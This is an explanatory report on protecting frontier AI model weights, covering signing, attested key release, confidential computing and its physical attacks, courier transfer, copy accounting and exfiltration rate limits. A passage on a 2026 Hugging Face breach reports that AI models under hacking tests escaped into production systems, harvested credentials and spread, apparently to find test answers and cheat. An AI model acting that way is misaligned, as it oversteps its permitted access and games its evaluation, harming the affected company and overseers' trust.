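Outsiders can verify very little of what the frameworks promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider", so a reader could not tell whether the company had kept its word. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores cover risk management in general, not just the security of weights, and they rate what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a company's actual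 security could be much better or worse than its score.

Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. Outsiders can see this by comparing the versions, but the documents don't show whether a company follows any of them.

Published estimates of the level that developers have reached are rare and informal. In May 2025, Thiergart thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though a few might have started on SL4 and some seemed to be much further behind. This was her impression from working with the companies, which did not publish the information. There is less doubt that developers fall short of SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, states that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach that level. It expects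 that, without a change of course, AI will be automating AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

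## How can weights be moved without being altered or read?

Weights rarely stay at one site. Some developers publish them, others send them to a cloud company or install them on a customer's machines, and even a developer that shares its models with nobody moves them between its data centres. Someone could alter or copy the files during any of these transfers. The delivery family (ALC_DEL) in the Common Criteria's life-cycle class covers part of this problem.

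### What the delivery family requires

Under the Common Criteria, the developer must document and use every procedure needed to keep the product secure on its way to the customer. The evaluation manual treats integrity as important for every product, but secrecy as important only for some, depending partly on the objectives in the security target. It mentions encryption as a way to keep software secret, but does not require it. A sponsor that wants evaluators to judge whether a thief could read the weights in transit should therefore list secrecy as an objective. Otherwise, a developer might pass even if it sent the weights unencrypted, with a valid signature.

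The family has only one component, so the wording is the same at EAL2 and EAL7. The strength of the procedures should instead match the attacker the product is meant to resist, so that delivery is not the weak point in an otherwise secure process. Shrink wrap or a sealed envelope may be enough for an ordinary product, but neither is enough for weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce.

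Evaluators also look for evidence that staff follow the procedures. They can visit the distribution site, inspect the product in transit, order it through the normal channel or ask users how it reached them. If the developer hasn't delivered the product to anyone yet, they can ask for a dry run.

Delivery covers only the finished product's journey to the customer. Transport between the developer's own sites falls under development security. If a developer sends a checkpoint from its training cluster to a second data centre for fine-tuning, evaluators would examine the transfer under development security. They would examine it as a delivery if the developer were sending the finished model to a bank to run on the bank's own servers.

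A cloud company that hosts the model for the developer could count as either a development site or a customer. If the security target lists the company's data centre as a development site, evaluators examine how the company guards the weights after they arrive. If the company counts as a customer, the delivery family covers the weights only until they reach the company.

### Signing published weights

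Anyone may read published weights, so delivery only has to protect their integrity. Users can check a digital signature to confirm that the files they downloaded are the ones the developer released.

Until recently, there was no common format for signing a model. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The developer signs a manifest instead of each file, so one signature can cover the weights, the tokenizer and the settings. The signature is stored in its own file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model.

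Developers can sign with a key they already have, but that key becomes a target for thieves, who could use it to sign altered models for as long as it stays valid. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explain the process, which has six steps:

1. The developer's training or release system obtains a token from an identity provider, which confirms the account or automated process it is running as.
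2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The signing tool hashes every file, writes the manifest and signs it.
4. The tool records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but lets nobody change or delete old ones.
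5. The developer uploads the model together with the signature, the certificate and proof that the log contains them.
6. The user's tool checks the certificate, the log entry and the signature, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

The user has to tell the tool whose signature to expect. An attacker could upload an altered model under a name that differs from the developer's by one letter, and sign it with the attacker's own account. The signature would be genuine and the files would match the manifest, so the check would fail only if the user had told the tool to expect the real developer's signature.

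Temporary keys also leave the developer's identity exposed. Someone who takes over the developer's release account can obtain a certificate in its name and sign anything. The log makes these signatures visible to anyone who looks but cannot prevent them, although Sigstore says the log is there so that a rogue insider cannot release models as if the company had signed them. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the documentation for an earlier version of the signing software, therefore advises developers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity. If a company released 13 models in a year and the log contained 14 signatures, someone at the company would have to notice the extra one.

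A public log also reveals when a company signs something, which a developer of closed models might not want competitors to see. The developer could run a private copy of Sigstore, which the format allows, but then outsiders could not monitor the log.

Users should check the signature before they load the model, because some model files are in Pickle, a format that can run hidden programs when someone opens the file. Help Net Security reports that attackers have distributed malicious model files, and that researchers at F5 Labs don't consider a hub's own scans a guarantee of safety. A signature shows who released such a file but doesn't make it harmless.

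There is little public evidence on how many developers sign their models. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the format, says NVIDIA's model catalogue is adopting it. In 2024, before the format existed, Schorlemmer and colleagues found that few of the models they examined on Hugging Face had signatures. Sigstore has proposed that sites like Hugging Face verify signatures when developers upload models and sign any that arrive unsigned. This would help, but a signature the site adds can show only that the files have not changed since upload.

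### What the breach of Hugging Face did to hosted models

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the models used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes uploads, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions in four and a half days.

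Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the absence of altered packages does not prove that the intruders lacked the access to alter one.

According to the OpenAI statement quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the intruding models were looking for the solutions to a test so that they could cheat on it. They had no obvious reason to change anyone's weights, but a saboteur with the same access might have had one. The incident therefore provides little evidence of how well the hosted files would survive a deliberate attack.

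Most users had to take Hugging Face's word for the result. The site displays hashes for large files, but an intruder with enough access could have replaced those too. If the developer had signed the model on its own systems before uploading it, users could check the download without trusting the site. A signature added by the site would be less useful, because an intruder might have stolen the signing credentials.

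### Leaks by recipients

Delivery can work perfectly and the developer can still lose custody afterwards. Both of the leaks that RAND lists as irreversible fit this pattern.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to approved researchers under a noncommercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, so anyone with a decent internet connection and an ordinary hard drive could download and store a copy. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but it could not delete copies people had already downloaded.

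In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. The French company Mistral soon confirmed that it was one of its older models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The leaked version's weights had been rounded to save space, and it carried a watermark, which can help identify a leaked copy.

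There is no evidence that anyone altered the weights on their way to the researchers who received LLaMA from Meta or to Mistral's customer. An evaluator who examined only the deliveries might well have passed both. A signature would have made the leaked LLaMA files more useful by proving that they were genuine. A licence can give the developer grounds to sue the person responsible for a leak, but the leaked weights remain public. To keep custody after delivery, a developer has to let the recipient use the weights without being able to read them.

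### Releasing the key only to approved machines

The developer can protect the weights in transit by encrypting them and controlling which machines get the key. It can send the encrypted files over ordinary networks, days in advance if necessary, because they are unreadable without the key. Common encryption methods also detect changes, so a machine will reject a file altered in transit.

The key travels separately. In a typical arrangement:

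1. The recipient's machine starts in a protected mode, hashes the software it loads and creates a temporary key pair inside its protected memory.
2. The developer's key service sends the machine a random number.
3. The machine returns a signed attestation that contains the software's hashes, the random number and the temporary public key.
4. The key service checks the attestation and, if it is satisfactory, encrypts the key to the weights with that public key.
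5. The machine decrypts the key and then the weights, all within its protected memory.

The person who runs the machine never sees the key or the readable weights. Everything depends on the checks in the fourth step:

| What the key service checks | What could go wrong without the check |
|---|---|
| The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer | An ordinary computer could pose as a protected one |
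| The random number is the one it just sent | An attacker could reuse an old attestation |
| The software's hashes are on the approved list | A genuine machine could run a program that saves the weights to disk |
| Debugging functions are off | An operator could look inside the protected memory |
| The chip is one that the developer has registered | The key could go to a genuine machine in an attacker's workshop |

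An attestation ordinarily shows what kind of hardware is running, but not where it is or who has physical access to it. The last check is therefore needed even for an approved type of chip, which some developers may assume is safe anywhere.

An approved list is hard to maintain. If 500 servers install a new driver overnight and nobody has added it to the list, none of them will get the key when they restart. Approving a program with a flaw that lets users read its memory is a worse mistake, because the attestation will be correct and the weights will still be exposed.

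The developer can also withdraw a model by having the key service stop releasing the key. Machines that restart can then no longer open the weights. A machine that is already running keeps its readable copy until it restarts, unless the approved software requests permission again at regular intervals and deletes the weights if permission is refused.

Evaluators could test such a system more easily than many other security measures. They could request the key from a machine with debugging on, an outdated driver or an unregistered chip, and check that the service refuses each time.

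Under this method, researchers who wanted LLaMA's weights so that they could inspect and retrain them could have done so only inside a locked machine, with programs that Meta had approved. A bank that only wants answers from a model would lose much less.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

Key release depends on a protected mode called confidential computing, which began with ordinary processors. The processor encrypts part of the machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the operating system and the machine's administrator can read only scrambled data.

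A large language model runs mostly on accelerators, the specialised chips that do its calculations, so the protection has to extend to them. NVIDIA introduced this with its H100 chip. A protected program on the ordinary processor first checks the accelerator's attestation and sets up a shared encryption key with it. Data then travels between the two chips encrypted, and the accelerator blocks outside access to the memory that holds the weights. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model requests on this chip, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Most of the slowdown came from moving data between the chips, which takes a smaller share of the time when a request needs more calculation.

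A model spread over many accelerators also sends data between them. In their draft standard for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues call for encryption on all such links. They want the weights to stay encrypted from their origin until they are inside the accelerator. Before decrypting anything, the accelerator must block the host computer's access to the memory involved, and it must encrypt any results before restoring that access. The accelerator would also store its keys in a separate secure component that the host cannot read.

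Under this design, an attacker who controlled the whole host computer would still be unable to read the weights. Current products offer less protection. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, both memory isolation and code verification depend on the ordinary processor, so a flaw in one company's processor can expose weights on another company's accelerator. The draft mentions a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that does not require the ordinary processor to be trustworthy. However, the draft warns that developers need to involve chip makers early because new hardware security features take years to build.

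Buyers should also check that the features work. Under the draft, organisations should test a sample of accelerators before accepting a shipment. The tests should confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A defect in one of these functions could otherwise go unnoticed for years, because it would not change the model's answers.

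### Attacks by someone who has the machine

Confidential computing protects best against attackers who break in over a network. It protects less well against a customer who wants to steal the weights, because the customer has physical access to the machine and can open it.

Academic researchers published several attacks of this kind in 2025. In each, the attacker fits a small circuit board between the server's memory and the rest of the machine. The memory is encrypted, but the methods in use always encrypt the same data at the same location in the same way, which the attacker can exploit.

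- Battering RAM used about $50 of parts to redirect memory traffic on servers with an older type of memory, and got past the protections of both Intel and AMD.
- WireTap recorded the traffic on similar servers and extracted an Intel processor's attestation key.
- TEE.fail, the attack that would let an operator forge evidence of a training run, did the same on servers with the current type of memory and affected both Intel and AMD.

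None of these attacks read the accelerator's own memory, which is in the same package as the chip and is harder to tap. They did not need to, because keys taken from the ordinary processor were enough for TEE.fail to make work on NVIDIA accelerators appear to run in the protected mode when it did not.

For key release, a stolen attestation key is worse than a single machine that leaks data. A thief can use it to sign a false statement that an ordinary computer is a protected one, and the key service will then send that computer the key to the weights. If the service accepts any genuine chip, the thief can buy one and extract its attestation key at home, without access to the customer's data centre. Accepting only registered chips means the thief must get access to one of those.

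Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks, and AMD said it did not plan to fix the problem. NVIDIA said physical security could reduce the risk. These are fair descriptions of the products, but a developer that delivers weights to somebody it does not trust is still unprotected.

Thiergart and colleagues would like future accelerators to detect tampering and, where appropriate, respond by erasing sensitive data. They want this protection to cover the computing cores as well as the key storage, because the weights are readable in the cores while the model runs. Until such chips exist, keys should be released only to servers in guarded buildings. Encrypted weights can reasonably be sent to a cloud company with audited data centres where no staff member can open a server alone. Sending them to a customer's server in an ordinary office is risky, even if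 the server passes attestation.

### Carrying weights on physical media

For the most sensitive models, the SL5 draft prohibits direct network connections between weight enclaves. Anything too large for an enclave's egress limit, its cap on outgoing data, has to be carried between sites on encrypted physical media.

This is less impractical than it sounds. A 2-terabyte model fits on a single portable drive. If a courier needs 12 hours to take it to another site, the average speed is

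2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 43,200 seconds ≈ 46 million bytes per second,

or about 46 megabytes per second. Through a connection limited to 1 megabyte per second, the same transfer would take about 23 days.

Moving weights on drives is harder when developers have to do it often. A finished model may need to be moved only once, but machines that train a model together exchange updates constantly. The draft gives a speculative example in which sites could exchange updates on drives once a day during reinforcement learning. Today's clusters send such updates in seconds, so training across several sites would have to work very differently, if it remained possible at all.

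The draft rules are somewhat less strict for the wider SL5 network, which may connect several facilities. Traffic between facilities must pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the data.

The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" for the drives but doesn't list them. A sensible procedure would keep the drive and its key apart, so that no courier has both. Two people would travel with the drive in a sealed case, and the recipient would check the seal and the files' hashes before requesting the key. Afterwards, someone would have to erase or destroy the drive and record doing so, because it would still contain a full encrypted copy of the weights.

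An attacker can copy encrypted data as it crosses the internet without leaving a trace, and store it in the hope of obtaining the key later. To copy a sealed drive, an attacker has to get at it first, and a broken seal may reveal the attempt. The Common Criteria manual similarly says that sealed packages can show a loss of secrecy as well as integrity.

According to press reports, OpenAI staff delivered model weights by hand to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI had announced in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, for use by scientists from three US nuclear weapons laboratories. Few organisations have more experience of guarding secrets than Los Alamos, so the weights may be safer there than at many developers' own sites. But if the recipient runs a model on an isolated network, the developer cannot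 see how many copies exist or switch the model off remotely, and has to rely on the recipient's records, as Meta and Mistral did.

### Hosted access

Most customers of closed models send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights, so the delivery family has nothing to cover. The transfer of weights from the training cluster to the inference servers falls under development security, if the security target includes it at all.

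For custody, this is the safest arrangement because it adds no new holder of the weights. However, a model's answers still reveal some information about it. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models by sending carefully chosen requests, for less than $20. The rest of each model remained secret, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. Evaluators who check only how files move would miss this kind of leak.

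Integrity is the harder problem for the customer, who has no files to hash. The provider could substitute a cheaper model, or serve one that a saboteur had altered, and the connection would look the same. Encrypting the connection protects the answers in transit but doesn't verify which model produced them.

There is some evidence that hosted models differ from what customers expect. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models by statistically comparing their answers with those from Meta's published weights. The answers from 11 services did not match. The test could not establish why, but some providers may have rounded the weights to save money or used different settings, and neither has to involve bad faith. Such a test also needs a trustworthy copy of the model, which outsiders do not have when the model is closed.

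Sharif suggests, in a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that providers sign each answer with a signature that ties it to a particular version of the model, and claims that no system in commercial use does this yet. The signature would make it harder for a provider to deny later what it had sent, but it would still be only the provider's own statement about which version it used, like the model identifiers that some providers return today.

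Attestation could make that statement more convincing. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from the company's devices, already does something similar for software. The user's device encrypts a request so that only servers running software from a public list can read it. A developer of a closed model could extend this to weights by having each server hash them as it loads them and include the hash in its attestation. A customer could then compare that hash with the reference hash on the model's certificate without receiving the weights. Since the provider controls the servers, the comparison would be only as reliable as the chips' resistance to tampering by their owner.

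## What changes when a product can be copied and need not be manufactured?

Auditors of smartcard sites rely partly on counting chips, which works poorly for files. The argument that this matters for certifying the custody of weights runs as follows:

1. A thief who takes a manufactured item leaves one fewer behind.
2. A manufacturer that counts its items can therefore notice a theft by comparing the count with its records.
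3. Copying a file leaves the original in place and uses up nothing that the developer counts.
4. A correct count of the known copies is therefore no evidence that nobody has made another.
5. One unauthorised copy gives the thief the whole model, and the developer cannot take it back.

If all five statements are true, a developer cannot prove custody by counting copies. It has to show that nobody could have made an extra copy, or that it would have noticed if someone had.

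### How manufacturers and governments count

Nuclear material is the best-known example of control by counting. DOE's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry from the US Department of Energy, gives the formula that operators use for each area of a plant:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF is the material unaccounted for. PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the stock that staff find at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of uranium powder, receives 40, ships 30 and finds 109 at the end:

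(100 + 40 − 30) − 109 = 1 kilogram.

This does not prove theft, because nobody can weigh powder perfectly and some of it sticks to the equipment. If each of the four measurements has an independent uncertainty of 0.5 kilograms, the combined uncertainty is

√(4 × 0.5²) = 1 kilogram,

so measurement error could easily explain the difference. A gap of 5 kilograms would be much harder to explain. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, calls the same figure the inventory difference and uses statistical tests to evaluate it. Where a plant handles separate items, such as sealed fuel rods, the result should be exactly zero, and DOE treats anything else as a sign of a problem.

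Smartcard factories also handle separate items. Smartflex's *Site Security Target* (2022), which describes a site that packages security chips for cards, calls the method "zero balancing". Staff track every good and every failed part when it arrives, during production and when it leaves. The site presents this as a defence against theft by its own employees. For a batch of 10,000 chips, of which the factory ships 9,700 and scraps 295, with none left in stock, the balance is

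10,000 − 9,700 − 295 = 5.

Five chips are missing, and the site's staff know which batch they came from. If the staff record each handover, they may also be able to tell at which step the chips disappeared.

The balance includes scrap because a thief can study a rejected chip to find weaknesses in the good ones. If scrap weren't counted, an employee could also easily record five good chips as rejects and take them home. Another chip site's *Site Security Target* (2025) therefore requires an automated check or confirmation by two employees at every handover, for defective chips as well as working ones. The European rules for such sites, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), call for destruction that staff can trace piece by piece. In their example, a mill shreds the chips, cutting every edge of each one three times, while a camera records the process.

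### Why the balance fails for weights

A developer could keep the same kind of accounts for its weights. Suppose its register lists 400 copies of a model, and an employee secretly copies one of them to a private drive. At the end of the month, an auditor finds all 400 registered copies in their places. The developer has recorded no new copies and no deletions, so the balance is

(400 + 0 − 0) − 400 = 0.

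There are now 401 copies, but the accounts still balance. In accounting terms, the employee produced one copy and shipped one copy without recording either, so the two omissions cancel out.

Secretly making extra copies is much harder in a factory. A worker who made five extra chips would need silicon wafers, and the wafer count would then be wrong. Copying a file uses some network capacity and storage, and 2 terabytes is a lot of data, so a theft may well leave traces. But the developer has to be watching for those traces at the time or record them in logs, because they don't show up in a later count of the stock.

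International nuclear safeguards use accounting as the main measure, with seals and cameras to support it. For weights, a developer would have to reverse this order, relying primarily on barriers and monitoring and using the register mainly to identify which copies to protect.

### Why one lapse is enough

A factory can tolerate a small error rate. If it ships 1,000 payment cards a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going missing, it will lose about one card every ten years. A well-designed payment system gives each card its own keys, so a thief who steals one can attack only one account, and the bank can block the card as soon as someone reports it missing.

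Suppose a developer makes 1,000 authorised copies of a model each year, and each has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a theft. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one theft in a year is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

A failure rate of one in 10,000 might look excellent in a certificate for a chip site, but for weights it would leave roughly a one in ten chance each year of losing the model. Over five years, that chance rises to about 39%. The expected number of losses is the same as in the factory, but a single loss is far more serious because the thief's copy is as good as the developer's, and the thief can make a thousand more from it at almost no cost.

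### Flaws that the developer cannot correct

The Common Criteria's flaw remediation family (ALC_FLR) also depends on knowing who has the product. The first of its three components requires the developer to track every reported security flaw, work out a correction and tell users how to get it. The second adds a way for users to report flaws and requires safeguards against corrections that introduce new ones. The third requires the developer to send flaw reports and corrections promptly to registered users who might be affected. According to the Common Criteria manual, the developer should send out a report as soon as it has an interim solution, even if that solution is to turn the product off.

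This works very well for a model that runs only on the developer's servers. Suppose the developer discovers, six months after release, that a certain kind of question gets the model to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. The developer can install a new filter on all 500 servers, or take the model out of service the same day, without customers having to do anything.

A developer cannot correct a stolen copy or turn it off. The thief is not a registered user, will not install the filter and may have stolen the model because it answers such questions. Publishing the weights creates the same difficulty, since a developer can release a corrected version but cannot make people delete the old one.

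The family also has no procedure for theft, because a stolen copy is not a flaw in the product. A developer could therefore pass at the third component without a plan for what to do if its weights appeared on a forum. The people at risk from the stolen copy might never have used the model, so a message to registered users would not reach them. A sponsor could fill this gap by adding a procedure for lost custody to the security target. The procedure could specify, for example, who investigates a suspected theft, which authorities the developer tells and which capabilities it warns them about.

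### Who benefits from the certificate

A company that buys a certified firewall relies on it to protect its own network. If the firewall is weak, the buyer suffers, so buyers have good reason to ask for certificates and pay more for certified products.

Custody of weights mostly protects people other than the customer. Suppose a bank uses a hosted model to summarise documents, and someone steals the weights. The bank's service continues and its summaries are just as accurate. But the developer has lost much of the value of its investment, and the public is at risk if the thief misuses the model. RAND distinguishes developers' long-standing commercial reasons for security from newer concerns about the public interest. It warns that if one company's security team has an idiosyncratic view of the threats, the effects could reach far beyond the company.

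There are exceptions. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an article based on an interview with two people who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, gives the example of a model that detects financial fraud, whose weights could help criminals learn to avoid detection. A bank that relied on such a model would care a great deal about its custody. Customers also benefit directly from the integrity of any model they use, because tampering changes the answers they receive.

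A certificate that covers both custody and integrity would therefore serve the public as well as customers, but only customers have much influence over its contents. They can refuse to buy a model without an integrity certificate. The public buys nothing from the developer, so it cannot demand custody certification in the same way. The sponsor of an evaluation decides which threats to list in the security target. If the sponsor is the developer, it may choose threats that matter to its business and leave out some that matter more to everyone else.

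### Other products that people can copy

Software, like model weights, consists entirely of files, and so does a chip before the factory makes it, so evaluators have been examining the protection of copyable files under development security for decades. This is a good objection to any claim that existing standards cannot handle weights.

Smartcard sites treat files differently from chips. Smartflex's clients send it confidential data in encrypted form for loading onto chips. Smartflex keeps this data on dedicated servers, limits who can use the decryption key and separates the production network from the internet, but it does not try to balance the data. The Joint Interpretation Library's rules allow a site that handles only electronic data to use a network barrier in place of a physical one. An evaluator adapting a chip-site audit to weights should therefore start with the part about data.

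But unlike stolen chip designs, stolen weights are ready to run on suitable hardware. A thief who steals a design still needs a factory, or at least the skill to find a weakness in it. The European rules add that modern designs involve huge databases and specialised tools. Obtaining anything useful would take so long that someone would probably notice, even if an insider helped.

Most security products should also remain reasonably safe if their design leaks. For example, engineers have long tried to build encryption so that an attacker who knows everything except the key still cannot read the messages. Model weights have no similar protection once they leak, because anyone with a copy has the model itself.

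### Size, hardware and age

RAND argues that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. An employee could memorise a password or photograph a page of source code, but not a model's weights. However, the four-bit version of a trillion-parameter model takes up only half a terabyte and would fit on an ordinary portable drive. Size makes a theft slower and more conspicuous, but it does not affect the balance, because every registered copy is still in place after an extra one is made.

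A thief also needs expensive chips. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a half-terabyte model needs at least

500 ÷ 80 = 6.25, or seven chips.

A standard server has eight chips. If each rents for $3 an hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. This would deter most amateurs, but not a criminal group that expected to steal millions of dollars, and certainly not a state. Hardware limits how widely a thief can use the model more than whether the thief can use it at all. One server cannot serve millions of users, but it may be enough for a small team planning cyberattacks.

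The objection about age is more persuasive, because a stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, and the best open-weight models are not far behind the closed ones. CBS News reports a claim by Moonshot, which has an obvious interest in the comparison, that Kimi K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Once anyone can download a model as capable as the stolen one, the thief gains little from the theft, and the developer might reasonably relax its protection of the older model.

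A model's abilities do not decline with age. If it could help someone make a weapon when it was new, it can still do so five years later, probably on cheaper hardware. Some dangers fade because defenders catch up. For example, a model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers once companies have fixed the flaws it can find. Developers should therefore decide how long to protect a model based on what it can do and what is publicly available, not simply on its release date.

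None of these objections changes the fact that copying leaves no shortfall, which is the most important point for a certifier. They do weaken the claim that one lapse is always a disaster. A lapse might be disastrous for the newest and most dangerous models, but an old model that is no better than a free download hardly justifies an elaborate custody scheme. Stolen copies can't be recalled in either case, though this matters less as the model ages.

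### How armed forces account for cryptographic keys

Governments have long had to guard secrets that people can copy in seconds. Military encryption keys closely resemble model weights, because a copy works as well as the original and the owner may never notice that someone made it.

US rules combine counting with personal responsibility. A government glossary from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) defines accountability for this material as the principle that a named individual safeguards it and answers for its loss or misuse. Each type of item has a code indicating the minimum accounting controls it needs. The US Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) sets rules for the material from issue to disposal. When a new watch comes on duty, its supervisor and a witness inventory everything at the station, check opened key packages page by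 page, and both sign the list.

Page checks can show that a key has been removed, but not that someone has photographed it. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, exploited this when he sold key lists and other secrets to the Soviet Union, beginning in the late 1960s. He photographed much of the material with a miniature camera and left the originals in place, so an inventory would not have revealed the copying. The FBI arrested him in 1985 after a tip from his former wife, when his ring had been operating for about 17 years.

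One defence is to require a second authorised person to be present whenever anyone has access to the secret. U.S. Air Force rules apply this "two-person integrity" to all Top Secret keys and the equipment that generates them. Someone like Walker would then have to recruit or deceive a colleague. For weights, two-person approval can similarly protect exports and administrator access, but in normal operation software reads the files too often for people to approve each read.

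Keys are also short-lived. If a force changes its keys every day, a spy who copies Monday's key cannot use it to read Tuesday's messages. The force can also replace a key as soon as it suspects a theft, although the spy may still be able to read old messages that somebody recorded. A developer cannot limit the damage from a theft by changing its model's weights regularly, because the stolen model still works after the developer releases a new one.

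### How studios protect unreleased films

Unreleased films resemble weights in other ways. They are large, valuable files that pass through many companies, including editors, effects studios and dubbing houses. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major US studios, publishes security guidelines for these suppliers, and its Trusted Partner Network arranges for outside assessors to check them on matters such as access, networks and file handling. Each studio then decides whether to trust a supplier with its films.

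This precedent is encouraging because it shows that an industry can assess the custody of files across many independent sites. But the studio has leverage over its supplier that the public lacks over an AI developer. The studio owns the secret and is the supplier's customer, so it can demand an assessment and switch suppliers if the result is poor.

Studios rely on encryption to protect finished films. A cinema receives the film as encrypted files, and separately receives a key that works only on a particular playback server during the agreed dates. The studio can distribute thousands of copies without worrying much about where each one ends up, because the files are useless without the keys.

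A film must eventually appear on a screen, where somebody can record an inferior copy with a camera. The nearest equivalent for weights is distillation, which means training another model to imitate the first one's answers. This also tends to give an inferior copy, and it requires a good deal of computing. A leak from inside the production process is more serious because the file itself escapes. In 2009, an unfinished version of *X-Men Origins: Wolverine* appeared online about a month before its release, but the film still took more than $370 million at the box office. A studio needs secrecy only until the premiere and can survive losing it early, whereas a dangerous model may need protection for as long as its abilities exceed what is freely available.

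### Keeping custody of the keys

The armed forces' rules and the studios' encryption suggest the same remedy, which is to encrypt every copy of the weights and concentrate on guarding the keys. *Site Security Target* (2025) already has a rule of this kind for sensitive files at a chip site, where each key belongs to a named person. For a model with 400 registered copies, a developer could proceed as follows:

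1. Encrypt each copy with a different key.
2. Encrypt those 400 keys with a master key.
3. Keep the master key inside hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it.
4. Have the modules unlock a copy's key only for an approved machine, and require two people to approve any exception.
5. When a copy is no longer needed, destroy its key.

The modules are manufactured objects, so an auditor can again detect a theft by counting. If the developer has four in service and two in reserve, and someone steals one, the auditor will find five. Manufacturers already obtain Common Criteria certificates for devices of this type, so evaluators would know how to assess them. The auditor would also have to check the procedure for copying the master key from one module to another, because an unrecorded module would be as bad as an unrecorded copy of the weights.

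Destroying keys also gives the developer something close to a recall. If a backup tape goes missing, the developer can destroy the key to that copy, and whoever finds the tape will have 2 terabytes of data they cannot read. This works only if nobody else already has the key. Guidance from the US standards institute NIST therefore covers inventories of keys as well as access to them. A passage in CRE's *NIST Releases SP 800-57, Part 1, Rev. 3* compares a key to the combination of a safe, since even the strongest safe offers no protection once a burglar knows the combination.

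Changing the key does not protect copies that a thief already has. The developer can encrypt its own files again with a new key, but a thief who has both an encrypted copy and its old key can still open that copy.

The weights have to be decrypted for use, so 500 servers running a model hold 500 readable copies in their chips' memory, however well the developer guards the master key. Someone who copied one of these would not need any key, and the auditor would still count six modules. Confidential computing makes such copying harder but not impossible.

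Key custody therefore greatly reduces the number of places where a theft can succeed. A developer no longer has to protect every backup, drive and network link equally well, and can concentrate on the machines that decrypt the weights. An auditor needs evidence that no readable copy has left those machines, and counting the keys cannot provide it.

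## How could a developer show that no unauthorised copy was made?

A developer cannot prove by inspection that no unauthorised copy of its weights exists, so it has to argue from other facts, such as how fast data can leave its machines, what its logs contain and how often its staff detect simulated thefts. Each of these can make an undiscovered theft less likely, and an auditor can sometimes estimate by how much.

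### Limiting how much data can leave

Stealing weights over a network means moving a very large file, so a developer can protect them by slowing all outgoing traffic. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose such a limit under SC-7(10), the NIST control on preventing exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data). Hardware would enforce the limit at the edge of each weight enclave, and the limit should hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attempt.

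The draft adds the condition that the model must be much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Otherwise, the developer needs other controls.

English text averages about four characters per token, or four bytes. A service that sends out 10,000 tokens per second therefore needs a limit of at least 40,000 bytes per second. At that rate, a 2-terabyte model would take

2 × 10¹² ÷ 40,000 = 5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 579 days

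to leave. The table shows how quickly this protection shrinks as a service grows, and how much less time a thief needs for the version rounded to four bits.

| Limit, in tokens per second | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for half a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 579 days | 145 days |
| 100,000 | 58 days | 14 days |
| 1,000,000 | 5.8 days | 35 hours |

A thief who used the whole limit would leave no room for anyone else's answers, and users would soon complain. The thief would be safer using only the spare capacity that the developer keeps for busy periods. If normal traffic is 10,000 tokens per second and the limit is 20% higher, half a terabyte would take about two years to leave this way. If normal traffic is a million tokens per second, with the same 20% margin, it would take about a week.

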